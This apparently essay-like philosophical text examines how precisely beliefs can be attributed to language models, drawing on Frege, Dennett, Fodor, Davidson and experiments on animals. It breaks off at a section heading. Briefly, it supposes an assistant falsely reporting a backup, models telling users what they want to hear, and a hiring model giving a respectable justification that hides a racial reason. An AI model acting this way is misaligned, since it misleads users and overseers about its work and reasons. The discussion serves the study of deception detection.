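# Attributing fine-grained beliefs to language models from their outputs

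## What it means to attribute a precise belief

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people who use and study these models often describe them as having beliefs. They might say that a model "thinks" a meeting is on Tuesday or "knows" that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers use the word "belief" broadly, to include everyday convictions as well as religious and political ones. In this sense, a belief is a state that represents something as true and helps guide what a system says and does. The content of a belief is what the system believes, which English usually expresses in a "that" clause, as in "believes that the key is in the drawer."

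Attributing a belief means choosing a "that" clause to state it, and several clauses may fit the same evidence. Suppose an assistant with access to a calendar writes "the meeting is on Tuesday". The model may believe that the meeting is on Tuesday, or only that the calendar lists it under Tuesday, or only that the user calls it the Tuesday meeting. It would write the same sentence in each case, and it could write that sentence even if it believed nothing.

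### Three separate questions

Whether a system has beliefs, what those beliefs are, and which entity holds them are separate questions.

Much of the dispute about language models has been over whether they have beliefs at all. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) conceded that models may not have them in the sense that people do, but gave reasons for using the word anyway, one being that strict definitions of belief also rule out many beliefs that real people hold. The objection and the reply came up again at a talk on medical decisions by language models, which Jessica (2026) recounts in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*. An audience member protested at the word "beliefs", and the speaker answered that it is not clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent.

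The computer scientist Murray Shanahan raised a more specific objection, arguing that a bare language model does not really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. This reply removes an objection to attributing beliefs to models but does not prove that models have them, and Herrmann and Levinstein say they are open to finding that models have none.

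In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single hidden quantity, inferred from a model's outputs and read as its degree of belief, predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They found that for highly capable models, it predicts them well enough to make talk of beliefs useful.

Establishing that a model has beliefs would not settle what it believes. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, make this point about credences, degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean this literally, and that models plausibly have them, though the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that the tests used to measure credences may not track the truth, in which case most of the attributions would be false even if models do have credences.

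We rarely have to ask who holds the belief when a person says something, except when they are on a stage or at a press conference, where we don't take their words to show what they privately think. A language model can write as a helpful assistant in one conversation and as a flat-earther in the next, so the belief behind a sentence might belong to the underlying network, to the character, or to neither.

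### Fineness of grain

An attribution is fine-grained when it distinguishes between contents that are true in the same circumstances or concern the same things. The standard example uses two names for the planet Venus, "the morning star" and "the evening star". Anna looks east before dawn and sees a bright point of light that she has learned to call the morning star. When a friend asks whether the evening star is visible too, she says no, because she thinks it is a different body that appears after sunset.

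Anna believes that the morning star is visible but does not believe that the evening star is visible, although both names refer to Venus. Replacing one name with the other can therefore make a true belief report false. Outside belief reports, the replacement makes no difference to truth, so "the morning star is visible" and "the evening star is visible" are either both true or both false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives the argument for treating the two reports differently, using Superman and Clark Kent instead of Venus. It relies on a principle that the philosopher Saul Kripke called disquotation: if someone sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence, she believes what the sentence expresses. Anna accepts "the morning star is visible" and "the evening star is not visible", so she believes both. If swapping the names in a belief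 report always preserved its truth, Anna would also believe that the evening star is visible. She would then hold contradictory beliefs, even though she merely doesn't know that both names refer to Venus. So swapping the names must sometimes change whether a belief report is true.

Gottlob Frege, who raised the puzzle in 1892, concluded that a belief report concerns both a thing and how the person thinks of it. Philosophers known as Russellians hold instead that a name contributes only its bearer, so the two reports about Anna mean the same thing. Frege's account has trouble with reports that use the reporter's words rather than the believer's. If Bob Smith says "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics", the word "I" doesn't indicate how Alice thinks of him. Lederman (2021), in *Fine-grained semantics for attitude reports*, offers a theory on which two names for one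 thing can differ in meaning.

The puzzle reflects a disagreement about what contents are. On one view, the content of a belief is a proposition, understood as the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. Let M be the set of worlds in which the morning star is visible at that hour, and E the set in which the evening star is. If both names stand for Venus in every world, then M = E, and there is one content where Anna seems to have two. The difficulty is clearer in mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that 1 + 1 = 2 and "the cosine of 0 is 1" are both true in every possible world, so on this view anyone who believes one believes the other. Robert Stalnaker, the view's best-known defender, answers that mathematical beliefs are really about sentences, for example that the sentence "1 + 1 = 2" expresses a truth, but few philosophers have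 followed him.

The rival view treats propositions as structures of concepts, built much as sentences are built from words. The concept of the morning star differs from the concept of the evening star, so Anna's case involves two propositions. Structure also distinguishes propositions that contain the same concepts. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

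The possible-worlds view handles half-formed beliefs better. A small child says "Daddy is a doctor" long before grasping what a doctor is. Stalnaker can say that the child rules out some of the possibilities in which Daddy is not a doctor, and rules out more with age. It is harder to say which structure of concepts the child has at each stage. The choice between the two views affects what an investigator can hope to find. If contents are sets of worlds, Anna's two contents are the same, so there is no difference to test for.

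### Three accounts of belief

Suppose a being of unknown construction, Rudolfo, steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and behaves in every respect like his colleagues. Whether he believes that tax returns are due on April 15 depends on what a belief is, and so does the evidence we would need to determine exactly what he believes.

Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs that best make rational sense of its behaviour. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) calls the method for identifying these beliefs the intentional stance. The interpreter treats the system as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. The interpreter starts by attributing all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made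 available. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as a lie from a trusted friend. On Dennett's view, a system is a believer in the fullest sense if these predictions succeed reliably across a wide range of behaviour. Donald Davidson's radical interpretation, which recovers a stranger's beliefs and language together from behaviour, is a similar approach.

For an interpretationist, the evidence for what a system believes is the whole pattern of its behavior, and a sentence is only one part of that pattern. Dennett gives a reason not to rely too heavily on sentences, which is that their wording can be more precise than the beliefs behind them. In his example, a diner asks for some baked beans and the waiter replies, "Yes sir. How many?", but nobody who wants beans wants a particular number of them. Dennett argues that belief works the same way, because speech forces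 people to put into exact words convictions that "lack the hard edges verbalization endows them with".

Representationalists hold that a belief requires an internal state that carries its content and plays the right causal role. In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, Fodor (1980) says that to think that Marvin is melancholy is to stand in some relation to a representation whose content is that Marvin is melancholy, as opposed to morose or merely moping. The representation distinguishes this thought from the thought that Sam is melancholy, while believing, hoping and pretending are different relations to the same representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* states Fodor's view that a thinker believes that *p* if and only if there is a mental representation that means that *p* and the thinker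 holds it in the belief-like way. This includes drawing inferences from the representation and combining it with desires to produce action.

On this account, behaviour is a symptom of belief, and the direct evidence of a belief's content is the internal representation and its effects. The account also allows very fine distinctions between beliefs. Fodor argues that if thinking is computation, two thoughts can differ in content only if their underlying representations differ in form, so Anna must have different representations of the morning star and the evening star.

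Dennett's best-known objection uses the example of a chess program that, according to a rival designer, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description predicts the program's play very well, but nothing like it is written in the code. Fodor replies that a system can follow a rule without representing it. The program represents positions on the board, but it would need to represent a rule only if it consulted that rule. This reply saves the theory, but it means that some of the attributions that best predict behaviour no longer count as reports of explicit belief.

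Dispositionalists agree with interpretationists that Rudolfo's insides do not settle the matter. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel compares a belief to a personality trait. Being an extravert means being prone to act and react as extraverts do, whatever the brain mechanism. Believing that plaid dungarees are hideous means being disposed to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair, and so on. Some of these dispositions concern conscious experience, which Schwitzgebel counts as part of belief in the full sense.

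Since nobody can yet settle whether AI systems are conscious, Schwitzgebel proposes a substitute, "belief*", that drops the requirement. A language model has the belief* that P if:

- it consistently outputs P, or text of similar content, when someone asks about P directly;
- it often does so when P bears on something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies P, professes ignorance of P or denies what plainly follows from P;
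- it commonly draws the conclusions that follow from P and its other beliefs* when they matter to the text;
- these tendencies stay fairly stable unless new evidence against P turns up.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element stands two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model answered iron, then counted along the row in the same reply and arrived at cobalt. Schwitzgebel judged that it had no belief* on the matter, while models of that period did well enough on Paris being the capital of France. Later models may pass where those failed. But "text of similar content" is enough to satisfy the five conditions for belief*, so a model could meet them all for P and also for a close neighbour of P.

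All three accounts can separate Anna's two beliefs, because she talks and acts differently under the two names. They differ on cases where two contents would lead to the same behaviour. An interpretationist such as Dennett accepts that two schemes of interpretation may then be equally good, with no fact about which is right, which philosophers call indeterminacy. A representationalist can say that an internal state may still have one content and not the other, even though the behaviour doesn't show which. This is called underdetermination, and more evidence could resolve it.

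Which systems count as believers depends on the account too. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) note in *Belief* that, in most of the classic literature, a thermostat or a chess computer has beliefs only on a strongly dispositional view. Language models might qualify on more theories if their representations are complex enough. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models already meet key conditions of the main theories of representation.

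### How a language model produces text

Applying any of these accounts requires some knowledge of how a language model works. Herrmann and Levinstein explain this with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the numbers for "Orleans" reflect the "New" before it. A small neural network then transforms each list separately. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every token that could come next. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a very low one.

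Software then picks a token that the model rates as fairly likely, adds it to the prompt and repeats the process until the sentence is finished. A different pick at one step could have led the same model to word its answer differently, which is one more reason not to infer a belief directly from the exact wording.

A language model uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the network's settings, which training fixes and which stay the same from one conversation to the next. The network computes activations from these weights while it processes a particular text.

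In pre-training, the model receives the opening of a passage and predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After training on a large part of the internet, the model can continue almost any kind of text in almost any voice. Developers then fine-tune it, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and further training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. The result is the assistant that users meet, a character, or persona, with fairly stable manners and opinions. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that such fine-tuning also makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, so what an assistant says may partly reflect the raters' preferences as well as any belief.

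Philosophers have long distinguished standing beliefs, which a person has even when not thinking about them, from current judgements, which are active at a given moment. Someone asleep, for example, still has the standing belief that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that a neural network would hold standing beliefs in its weights and current judgements in its activations. If so, a model could keep its belief about Paris across conversations, but it would have a view about when a particular user's meeting takes place only while processing text about that meeting.

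Some beliefs may not be stored anywhere. Someone who believes there are eight planets also believes, in a sense, that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. Representationalists usually say that a person holds such a belief tacitly if it follows quickly from something stored. A correct answer to "Are there fewer than twenty planets?" therefore doesn't show that any state, in a person or a model, has exactly that content.

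The same weights can produce both a helpful assistant and a flat-earther, which raises the question of who holds a belief. If a standing belief is a state of the weights, the two characters share it. If a belief is a pattern in behaviour, an interpreter has some reason to credit them with different beliefs, because they behave differently.

### Why precision matters in practice

Suppose an assistant writes "I have backed up your files", but the backup has failed. On the usual understanding of lying, this is a lie only if the model believed that the files were not backed up. If it believed that the backup had worked, it made a mistake. If it believed only that it had issued the command, it claimed more than it had grounds for. These beliefs are similar in content, and the user reads the same words in each case, but the problems need different remedies. For example, training against deception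 would do little for a model that misread an error message.

Herrmann and Levinstein say that one of the main reasons to measure what models believe is to detect deception, and they propose four standards (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. They also worry that models may give misleading explanations. For example, a model that interviews job candidates might recommend one for an illicit reason, such as race, and offer a respectable justification. To check the justification, an employer would have to know which of the candidate's features the model relied on.

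Chalmers adds that the attitude matters as much as the content. A system that believes a war has broken out calls for a very different response from one whose goal is for a war to break out.

How fine the attribution must be depends on its use. Schwitzgebel asks only that it be good enough for the purpose at hand. For a traveller who wants to know which city to fly to, it hardly matters whether a model believes that Paris is the capital of France or that most people call it the capital. But an investigator deciding whether the assistant lied about the backup must distinguish the belief that the command ran from the belief that the files are safe.

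## What behaviour without language shows about an animal's beliefs

Animals cannot tell us what they believe, so we have to infer it from what they do. The philosopher Norman Malcolm thought that even a short episode could be enough. In his example, which Davidson retells in "Rational Animals" (1982), a dog chases a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak tree but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog misses the swerve, runs on to the oak, paws at the trunk and barks up into the branches. Someone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

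A dog chasing a cat might bark up an oak with no cat in it because it believes that the cat went up the oak. But the dog would do the same if it believed that the cat was in the oak now, or only that the thing it was chasing was somewhere overhead. Several philosophers have concluded from cases like this that we should not attribute beliefs to dogs at all. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, set out the argument in two premises: we are justified in attributing beliefs to animals only if we are justified in attributing specific beliefs to them, and we are never justified in attributing specific ones. The first premise is plausible, since we explain nothing by saying that a dog barks up a tree because of "a belief" without saying which one. Most of the debate has been about the second premise.

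### Davidson on descriptions and background beliefs

Davidson's case for the second premise starts with the test that separated Anna's beliefs about the morning star and the evening star, which replaces one description of a thing with another. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree around. Does the dog think the cat went up the oldest tree? Does it think the cat went up the tree it always climbs when something chases it? The blog Notes from the Wired summarises Davidson's point as being that these questions don't make sense.

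In *Can There Be Thought Without Words?*, Couto (2022) gives a more elaborate case. A dog called Fido wags his tail when his owner gets home, and we explain this by saying that Fido believes his owner is home. Fido's owner is the President of the United States, so we could also say that Fido believes the President is in the White House, or that the tallest man in the neighbourhood is in the President's official residence. Each version refers to the same man and building and explains the wagging equally well. Davidson claims that without speech we lack the evidence for "the fine distinctions we are used to making in the attribution of thoughts".

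Davidson also objects to the weaker claim that Fido has a belief about his owner, even if we can't say how Fido thinks of him. Philosophers call this a *de re* attribution, meaning one that identifies what a belief is about without capturing how the believer thinks of it. Davidson argues that a belief is about trees only if the believer has many other beliefs about trees, such as that they have leaves and that their roots take up water. None of these beliefs is required in particular, but without a good number of them there is no reason to say that the belief is about trees and not something else. Most of them must also be true, because someone with enough false beliefs about squirrels would no longer be thinking about squirrels. We can't check whether a dog has enough such beliefs without talking to it, so Davidson thinks the *de re* attribution is unjustified too.

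Davidson also argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it understands that beliefs can be false, and that only a creature with language can understand this. He admitted that he did not know how to prove the second claim. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, considers several readings of "understanding what a belief is" and argues that, under each reading, research on children and animals undermines one of the premises.

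Couto argues that Davidson was sceptical only about the evidence for animal thought, though he is often read as denying that animals think. Davidson wrote that his considerations "do not amount to a demonstration that language is necessary to thought", and when he discussed monkeys that cry out at danger, he said he was not arguing that they lack beliefs. On this reading, "Fido believes his owner is home" is a useful way to predict Fido, much as we might say that a heat-seeking missile "wants" to hit a plane. The description can be useful even if Fido doesn't literally have the belief, but Davidson's arguments don't rule out that he does.

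Couto also sees a difficulty for this more modest position. In one of Davidson's examples, a woman pulls on both ends of a string. She may want to move the ends in opposite directions, or she may be struggling against herself to see which side wins. We learn that she wants to break the string when someone tells us. But Davidson held that speech, too, always allows more than one good interpretation. If having several interpretations that fit is a reason to doubt that Fido has beliefs, it is also a reason to doubt that the woman does. Couto replies on Davidson's behalf that language brings in standards of correctness, which let us treat a speaker as acting for reasons, but concedes that this reply may not resolve the difficulty. The difficulty suggests that being unable to choose between several contents for Fido's belief is a poor reason to doubt that he has beliefs at all.

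Roskies objects to requiring speech before attributing beliefs. Davidson would credit a silent person with beliefs, and plenty of animal behaviour makes rational sense in the way his interpretationism requires. Roskies compares such behaviour to a rash, which is evidence of Lyme disease even though many rashes have other causes and some people with Lyme disease don't get one.

### Stich on beliefs we do not share

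Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, thought that the cases for and against animal beliefs were both strong. His case for them uses the example of a man who sees his wife put beer in the refrigerator. Hours later, while eating salty chips, the man says he would like a beer and goes to fetch one. It is hard to imagine explaining this without his beliefs and desires. The same explanation fits a dog if we leave out the remark and replace the beer with something a dog would like. Humans and other higher animals are so alike in behaviour and ancestry that it would be odd if the explanation worked only for humans.

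It is hard to say what the dog believes. Stich's dog, also called Fido, watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard and then digs at the spot. Fido doesn't know what bones do in a body. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale, and he couldn't understand the difference between a real bone and a plastic one coated in flavoured soy protein. If a person were this ignorant about bones, we would not say that he had beliefs about them. Similar arguments apply to "meat", "yard" and "bury", so we can't use those words to describe Fido's belief either.

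The philosopher David Armstrong had suggested that the dog has canine concepts that pick out roughly the same things as our words "bone" and "yard", and that our reports of its beliefs merely refer to those things. On his view, there is a fact about exactly what the dog believes, though finding it might take "generations of work by animal psychologists". In the terms of the previous section, this is underdetermination that more evidence could resolve.

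Stich replies that ordinary belief reports are not as loose as Armstrong needs them to be. Suppose that the only person who is going to audit Jones's class is also the only person who has seen a giant panda born in captivity. Jones believes that the department chairman will audit the class. It doesn't follow, on any reading of English, that Jones believes the chairman has seen a panda born. This objection doesn't defeat Armstrong's view, because he could invent a new verb that allowed such swaps. Stich's deeper objection is that the problem comes from the way we assign content to anyone's beliefs, not from how little we know about dogs.

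On Stich's account, we can state someone's belief in our own words only if that person shares enough of our other beliefs. Starzak and Newen point out that Davidson instead required many true beliefs. A creature could have no false beliefs and still share too few of ours for any of our sentences to express what it thinks. Experiments on dogs would not solve this problem. Couto quotes Stich's answer to the question of whether animals have beliefs, which paraphrases his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."

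Starzak and Newen reply that if attributions had to match exactly, Stich's argument would also rule out attributing beliefs to other people. No two people have the same background beliefs, and those of someone who lived 2,000 years ago would differ enormously from ours, but we still explain what such people did by their beliefs. We also accept inexact reports of what people we know well believe. In an example they take from Schwitzgebel, little Davy comes home crying after his first day with a new teacher, Ms. Sanchez, and his mother says he thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Davy doesn't know that she is Mexican, but the report still explains why he is crying.

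### Approximate contents

Glock (2020), in *Determinacy of content*, accepts that attributing beliefs to an animal would be empty unless something counted as its believing one content and not another, but denies that this requires language. An animal can think of a thing in one way and not another without having words for it, and we can narrow down the content by using the animal's needs and capacities to rule out ways it cannot think of the thing. Applied to the President's dog, Fido, the method would rule out "the President is home", because nothing Fido needs or can do depends on who holds an office. It would not rule out "the one who feeds me is here" or several similar contents, because Fido can recognise the man by smell and voice and depends on him for food. Glock calls the remaining indeterminacy an "imponderability of the mental" and does not think it prevents us from attributing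 beliefs to animals.

Beck (2019), in *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, is less hopeful that animals' thoughts can be described precisely. His example is a chimpanzee named Sarah. She chose a stick over a key when shown a person struggling to reach some bananas, and the key when shown a person stuck in a cage. Her researchers concluded that she had the concepts of intention, belief and knowledge. Others objected, and hundreds of studies later, researchers still disagree about how to describe what chimpanzees understand. Teaching Sarah a simple language did not help, because researchers then had to work out what her words meant.

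Beck explains this with an example from translation. A foreigner who hears Germans accept "Schnee ist weiss" learns very little from that sentence alone. But "Schnee" also appears in "Schnee ist kalt", and "weiss" in "Milch ist weiss", and by comparing many such sentences the foreigner can match German words with words in their own language. Beck argues that animal thoughts also have parts, but that these don't match our words. Describing such a thought is like describing the *Mona Lisa*. "A woman smirking slyly" is true of the painting, but there are many ways to smirk slyly and the painting shows only one. A list of the colours at every point would let someone reproduce the picture but wouldn't describe what it depicts. Beck adds that this is only an analogy and that animals needn't think in pictures.

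If Beck is right, an animal's belief could be definite even though no English sentence states it exactly, and the vagueness would be in our report. We could still show that one sentence is a worse approximation than another, which is all that Glock's method requires. Beck's reason for thinking that the parts of an animal's thought never match our words is weaker. He points out that even apes who learn some language never master the grammar of a three-year-old, but a creature could lack our grammar and still have a thought with a part that corresponds to "red". Starzak and Newen cite the grey parrot Alex, who could represent one object as red, as round and as wooden, and distinguish each property from others of its kind, so some parts of his thoughts seem to match our words fairly well.

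### Minimal belief and the piping plover

Starzak and Newen also argue against the premise that we must know what an animal believes before we can say that it has beliefs. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest because the smell of oleic acid sets off a fixed response, so anyone who knows that an ant has detected the smell can predict what it will do. A belief doesn't produce a fixed response. If Harry believes the sun is shining, he may go to the beach to get a tan or stay at home to avoid skin cancer, and we can't predict which without knowing what else he believes and wants.

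On this basis, they define a minimal kind of belief as a state that carries information, can lead to more than one response, and can combine with other information and with different motives. The state also has some internal structure, and the animal can revise it in light of new evidence. In the Ruhr-Universität Bochum press release *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), Newen gives the example of an animal that can use the information that food is available either to eat the food or to hide it.

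Clever-looking behaviour isn't enough to show that an animal has a particular belief. When a predator approaches on foot and a piping plover, a small shorebird, has a nest nearby, the bird pretends to have a broken wing, lures the predator away from the nest and then flies off. This isn't enough to show that the plover believes the predator will chase an injured bird, because the broken-wing display is the only thing a plover near its nest does once it has classed something as a predator. Plovers can learn that a particular person who has come close before without attacking is not dangerous, but this learning changes only what sets off the display.

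Starzak and Newen therefore credit the plover with what the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu representation, a single state that both describes a situation and directs a response to it. They allow that "there is a predator near the nest" may capture part of what the plover represents, though probably not precisely. The display fits "there is a predator here" and "lead that thing away" equally well, and nothing else the plover does favours one over the other. If an animal used the same information to hide on one occasion and to warn its mate on another, we would have a reason to prefer the description to the command.

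Starzak and Newen hold that a representation can be a belief to a greater or lesser degree, and that the degree can vary within one animal. Vervet monkeys have separate escape responses for eagles, snakes and leopards, and their representations of these predators do little except trigger those responses. On this view, their knowledge of social relations is more belief-like, because they use it in many different ways.

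Starzak and Newen answer Stich by interpreting each belief attribution relative to the kind of creature it describes. When we say that a three-year-old believes that Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, we mean that she has information about a person, his coming and a day, which explains why she starts painting him a picture. She need not be able to define "uncle". Similarly, rats in an eight-armed maze can learn that if they find ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning, they will find chocolate in arm 7 at midday. Starzak and Newen are willing to state the rat's belief in those words because the rat can recombine information about the type of food, its place and the time. This makes the attribution less precise, because "chocolate" now means whatever rats pick out when they tell chocolate from other food.

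### What scrub jays remember about hidden food

An experiment can give evidence that an animal believes one thing rather than another if the animal would behave differently in each case. Finding food is usually weak evidence of what exactly an animal believes. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task*, for example, reports that apes found rewards by associating them with locations, without keeping track of what was hidden when.

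In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson designed a test that an animal could not pass using simple associations with places. They used scrub jays, birds that hide food and come back for it later. According to the review *Time in mind*, the pair had raised the birds by hand to control what each one learned about whether worms rot. A jay hid wax worms, its favourite food, in one side of a sand-filled tray and peanuts in the other, with 120 hours between the two sessions. Four hours after the second session, it could search both sides. The worms had therefore been in the sand for either 4 or 124 hours, depending on which food the jay hid first.

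In training, one group of jays found that worms left for 124 hours had rotted. For a second group, the experimenters always swapped the old worms for fresh ones. Before the final tests, they removed all the food and replaced the sand so that the birds could not see or smell where it had been. Five birds in the first group completed the tests. Four of them searched the worm side first when the worms were 4 hours old, and all five searched the peanut side first when the worms were 124 hours old. The second group searched the worm side first both times.

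A jay that believed only that there was food in the tray would have had no reason to prefer either side, and one that believed only that the worms were on the left would have gone left after both delays. The jays did not simply forget worms faster than peanuts, since the second group still went to the worms after 124 hours. It is harder to exclude the possibility that the birds that knew about rotting went by how familiar each side seemed, because in the final tests they always did best by searching whichever side they had used more recently. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, report that a later experiment ruled this out. Other experiments showed that jays can also learn to look for food that ripens with time.

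The result does not show what the jays expected to find on the worm side after 124 hours. They might have believed that the worms had rotted, that they were gone, or only that nothing there was worth digging for. Clayton and Dickinson trained a third group by removing the worms during the long delay, as a thief would. These birds no longer showed a clear preference for the worm side after 124 hours, although most still searched it first. Learning that worms disappear shifted the jays' choices in the same direction as learning that worms rot, so we cannot tell from a jay's choice of side alone which of the two it believes.

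A tray with two sides also could not show whether a jay was looking for peanuts or merely avoiding worms. Worsfold and her colleagues gave jays four trays to search, two of which had never held any food. They also used pine nuts instead of peanuts and shortened the long delay to 76 hours. Only four of the 11 birds completed both tests. After 4 hours, all four went to the worm tray first, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times. After 76 hours, one started with the pine nuts, one with the worms and two with trays that had always been empty. Over the whole 20 minutes of that later test, the birds searched the pine-nut tray most on average, but with so few birds the difference was not statistically significant. Worsfold and colleagues take the results to support the earlier findings. The results are good evidence that a jay expects worms in a particular tray after a few hours, but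 much weaker evidence that it later expects nuts in another.

A jay might remember hiding worms on the left five days ago, or only know that the worms on the left are now stale. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, points out that tests of this kind cannot distinguish remembering an event from updating information. People can know when and where an event happened without remembering it, as everyone alive does with the signing of the Declaration of Independence in Philadelphia on July 4, 1776.

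However, the jays do seem to store more than whether each hiding place is worth searching. According to *Why might animals remember?*, they change their predictions about hidden food when they discover that other food of the same kind has decayed faster or slower than expected. A jay could hardly do this if it had stored only "don't search the left side". It has to combine what it hid, how long ago it hid it, and what it has learned since. Starzak and Newen require this kind of flexibility of a belief.

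Another experiment distinguished memory for where food was from memory for what its container looked like. Seven Eurasian jays watched someone put food under one of four cups. Neuroscience News' *Bird Brains* reports that after a delay, with the cups in new positions, the birds picked the right cup by its appearance 70 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. A bird that remembered only the food's position in the row would have gone to the wrong cup.

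### Whether a pigeon knows it has just eaten

Zentall's review also describes an experiment that tested whether pigeons can report that they have just been fed. In the first stage, the pigeons learned to get more food by pecking a red light if they had just been fed and a green light if they had not. Zentall treats the lights as a way of asking the pigeon whether it has been fed. In a separate stage, the birds learned that pecking vertical lines brought food and pecking horizontal lines did not.

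The test combined the two stages without warning. A pigeon saw vertical lines and got food, or saw horizontal lines and got none, and the red and green lights came on straight afterwards. The pigeons chose correctly more than 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. But they might have been relying on which lines they had seen, or on whether they had expected food. The experimenters also included trials with the outcomes reversed, so that food followed the horizontal lines but not the vertical ones. Relying on either cue would now lead a pigeon to the wrong colour, yet the pigeons chose correctly more than 80 percent of the time. Zentall suggests that they did better because the surprise made the outcome more memorable.

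The pigeons' choices depended on whether food had actually come, which rules out the possibility that they were using only "the lines were vertical" or "food was due". The result leaves open whether a pigeon represents that it has eaten, that food appeared, or that it can still taste grain, because the coloured lights came on immediately after the food. A longer gap between the food and the lights might rule out taste. It would do less to separate "I ate" from "there was food here", since the two always went together in this experiment.

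Some pairs of contents are even harder to separate. Researchers who study whether animals understand other minds have long argued over whether a chimpanzee can represent that another chimpanzee *sees* some food, or only that its eyes point towards the food with nothing in the way. *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* treats this as a case of the general puzzle of whether a state represents a distant fact or the nearer evidence for it. The pigeon experimenters could bring food after the "wrong" lines, but an experimenter can only show a chimpanzee that another animal sees something by giving it an observable sign, and the chimpanzee might be responding only to that sign.

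## What changes when the evidence is text

We might expect text to show what a system believes more precisely than bodily behaviour does, mainly because sentences have parts, such as a subject, a tense and the word "not", that digging and pecking lack. The pigeons that reported whether they had just eaten could peck only a red light or a green one, so their choices could not separate "I ate" from "there was food here". Similarly, a jay might avoid the same side of a tray whether it believed that the worms had rotted or that a thief had taken them. A language model can write a different sentence for each of these possibilities.

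Text also allows follow-up questions. Davidson thought we could not tell whether a dog had enough background beliefs to believe anything about trees, but we can ask a model whether trees have leaves. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) imagine telling a model that someone called Lu is a professor of French history and asking it to describe Lu. It might reply that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. If it also made up the detail that Lu teaches at Harvard, we could predict that it would place Lu's office in Cambridge. A researcher can also ask about Lu in hundreds of wordings, or go back to an earlier point in the conversation and change one word.

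However, these answers show what a model believes only if its sentences mean what they would mean coming from a person, and if the model is stating what it takes to be true.

### Solving for belief and meaning together

Suppose a walker points at a beech and says "That's an elm." She may have mistaken the tree for an elm, or she may know what kind of tree it is and use the word "elm" for beeches. If we knew what she meant by the word, we could work out what she believed, and vice versa, but we can't work out either from the remark alone.

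The philosopher W. V. Quine described an extreme version of this problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist studying an unknown language hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", because the speakers never see one without the other. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of it. Quine held that several translations would fit even a complete record of what the speakers say and when they say it, and that no further fact makes one of them right.

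In 1973 Davidson proposed a method for this kind of task, called radical interpretation. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) explains that the interpreter shares no language with the speaker and has no translator, so she can't ask him what he means. She can observe the objects and events that make his sentences true. She therefore takes the idea of truth for granted and looks for a theory that derives the conditions under which each sentence is true from the sentence's parts. To get started, she has to assume that he is mostly right about his surroundings. If he says "es regnet" mostly when it rains, she takes it to mean that it is raining. She needs that interpretation before she can discover that he was wrong one afternoon, when he mistook water from a neighbour's hose for rain.

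David Lewis replied in 1974 with an imaginary man named Karl, in a passage that Chalmers quotes. We know everything about Karl as a physical system but nothing about what he believes, wants or means, and we have to work out all three. Lewis wanted to state the contents of Karl's beliefs both in our language and in Karl's. He allowed more evidence than Davidson, who used only behaviour, because the physical facts include the state of Karl's brain. Lewis admitted that this was not a real-life task. Chalmers points out that it is closer to one for an AI system, because researchers can know almost everything about the computation, including what the system would do in other conditions.

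We still have to interpret a model that writes in English, just as we had to interpret the walker, who also spoke English. The disquotation principle, which we used to distinguish Anna's beliefs about the morning star from her beliefs about the evening star, applies only to someone who accepts a sentence sincerely, reflectively and competently. We need some reason to think that a model accepts sentences in this way before we apply the principle to it.

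### Whether a model asserts anything

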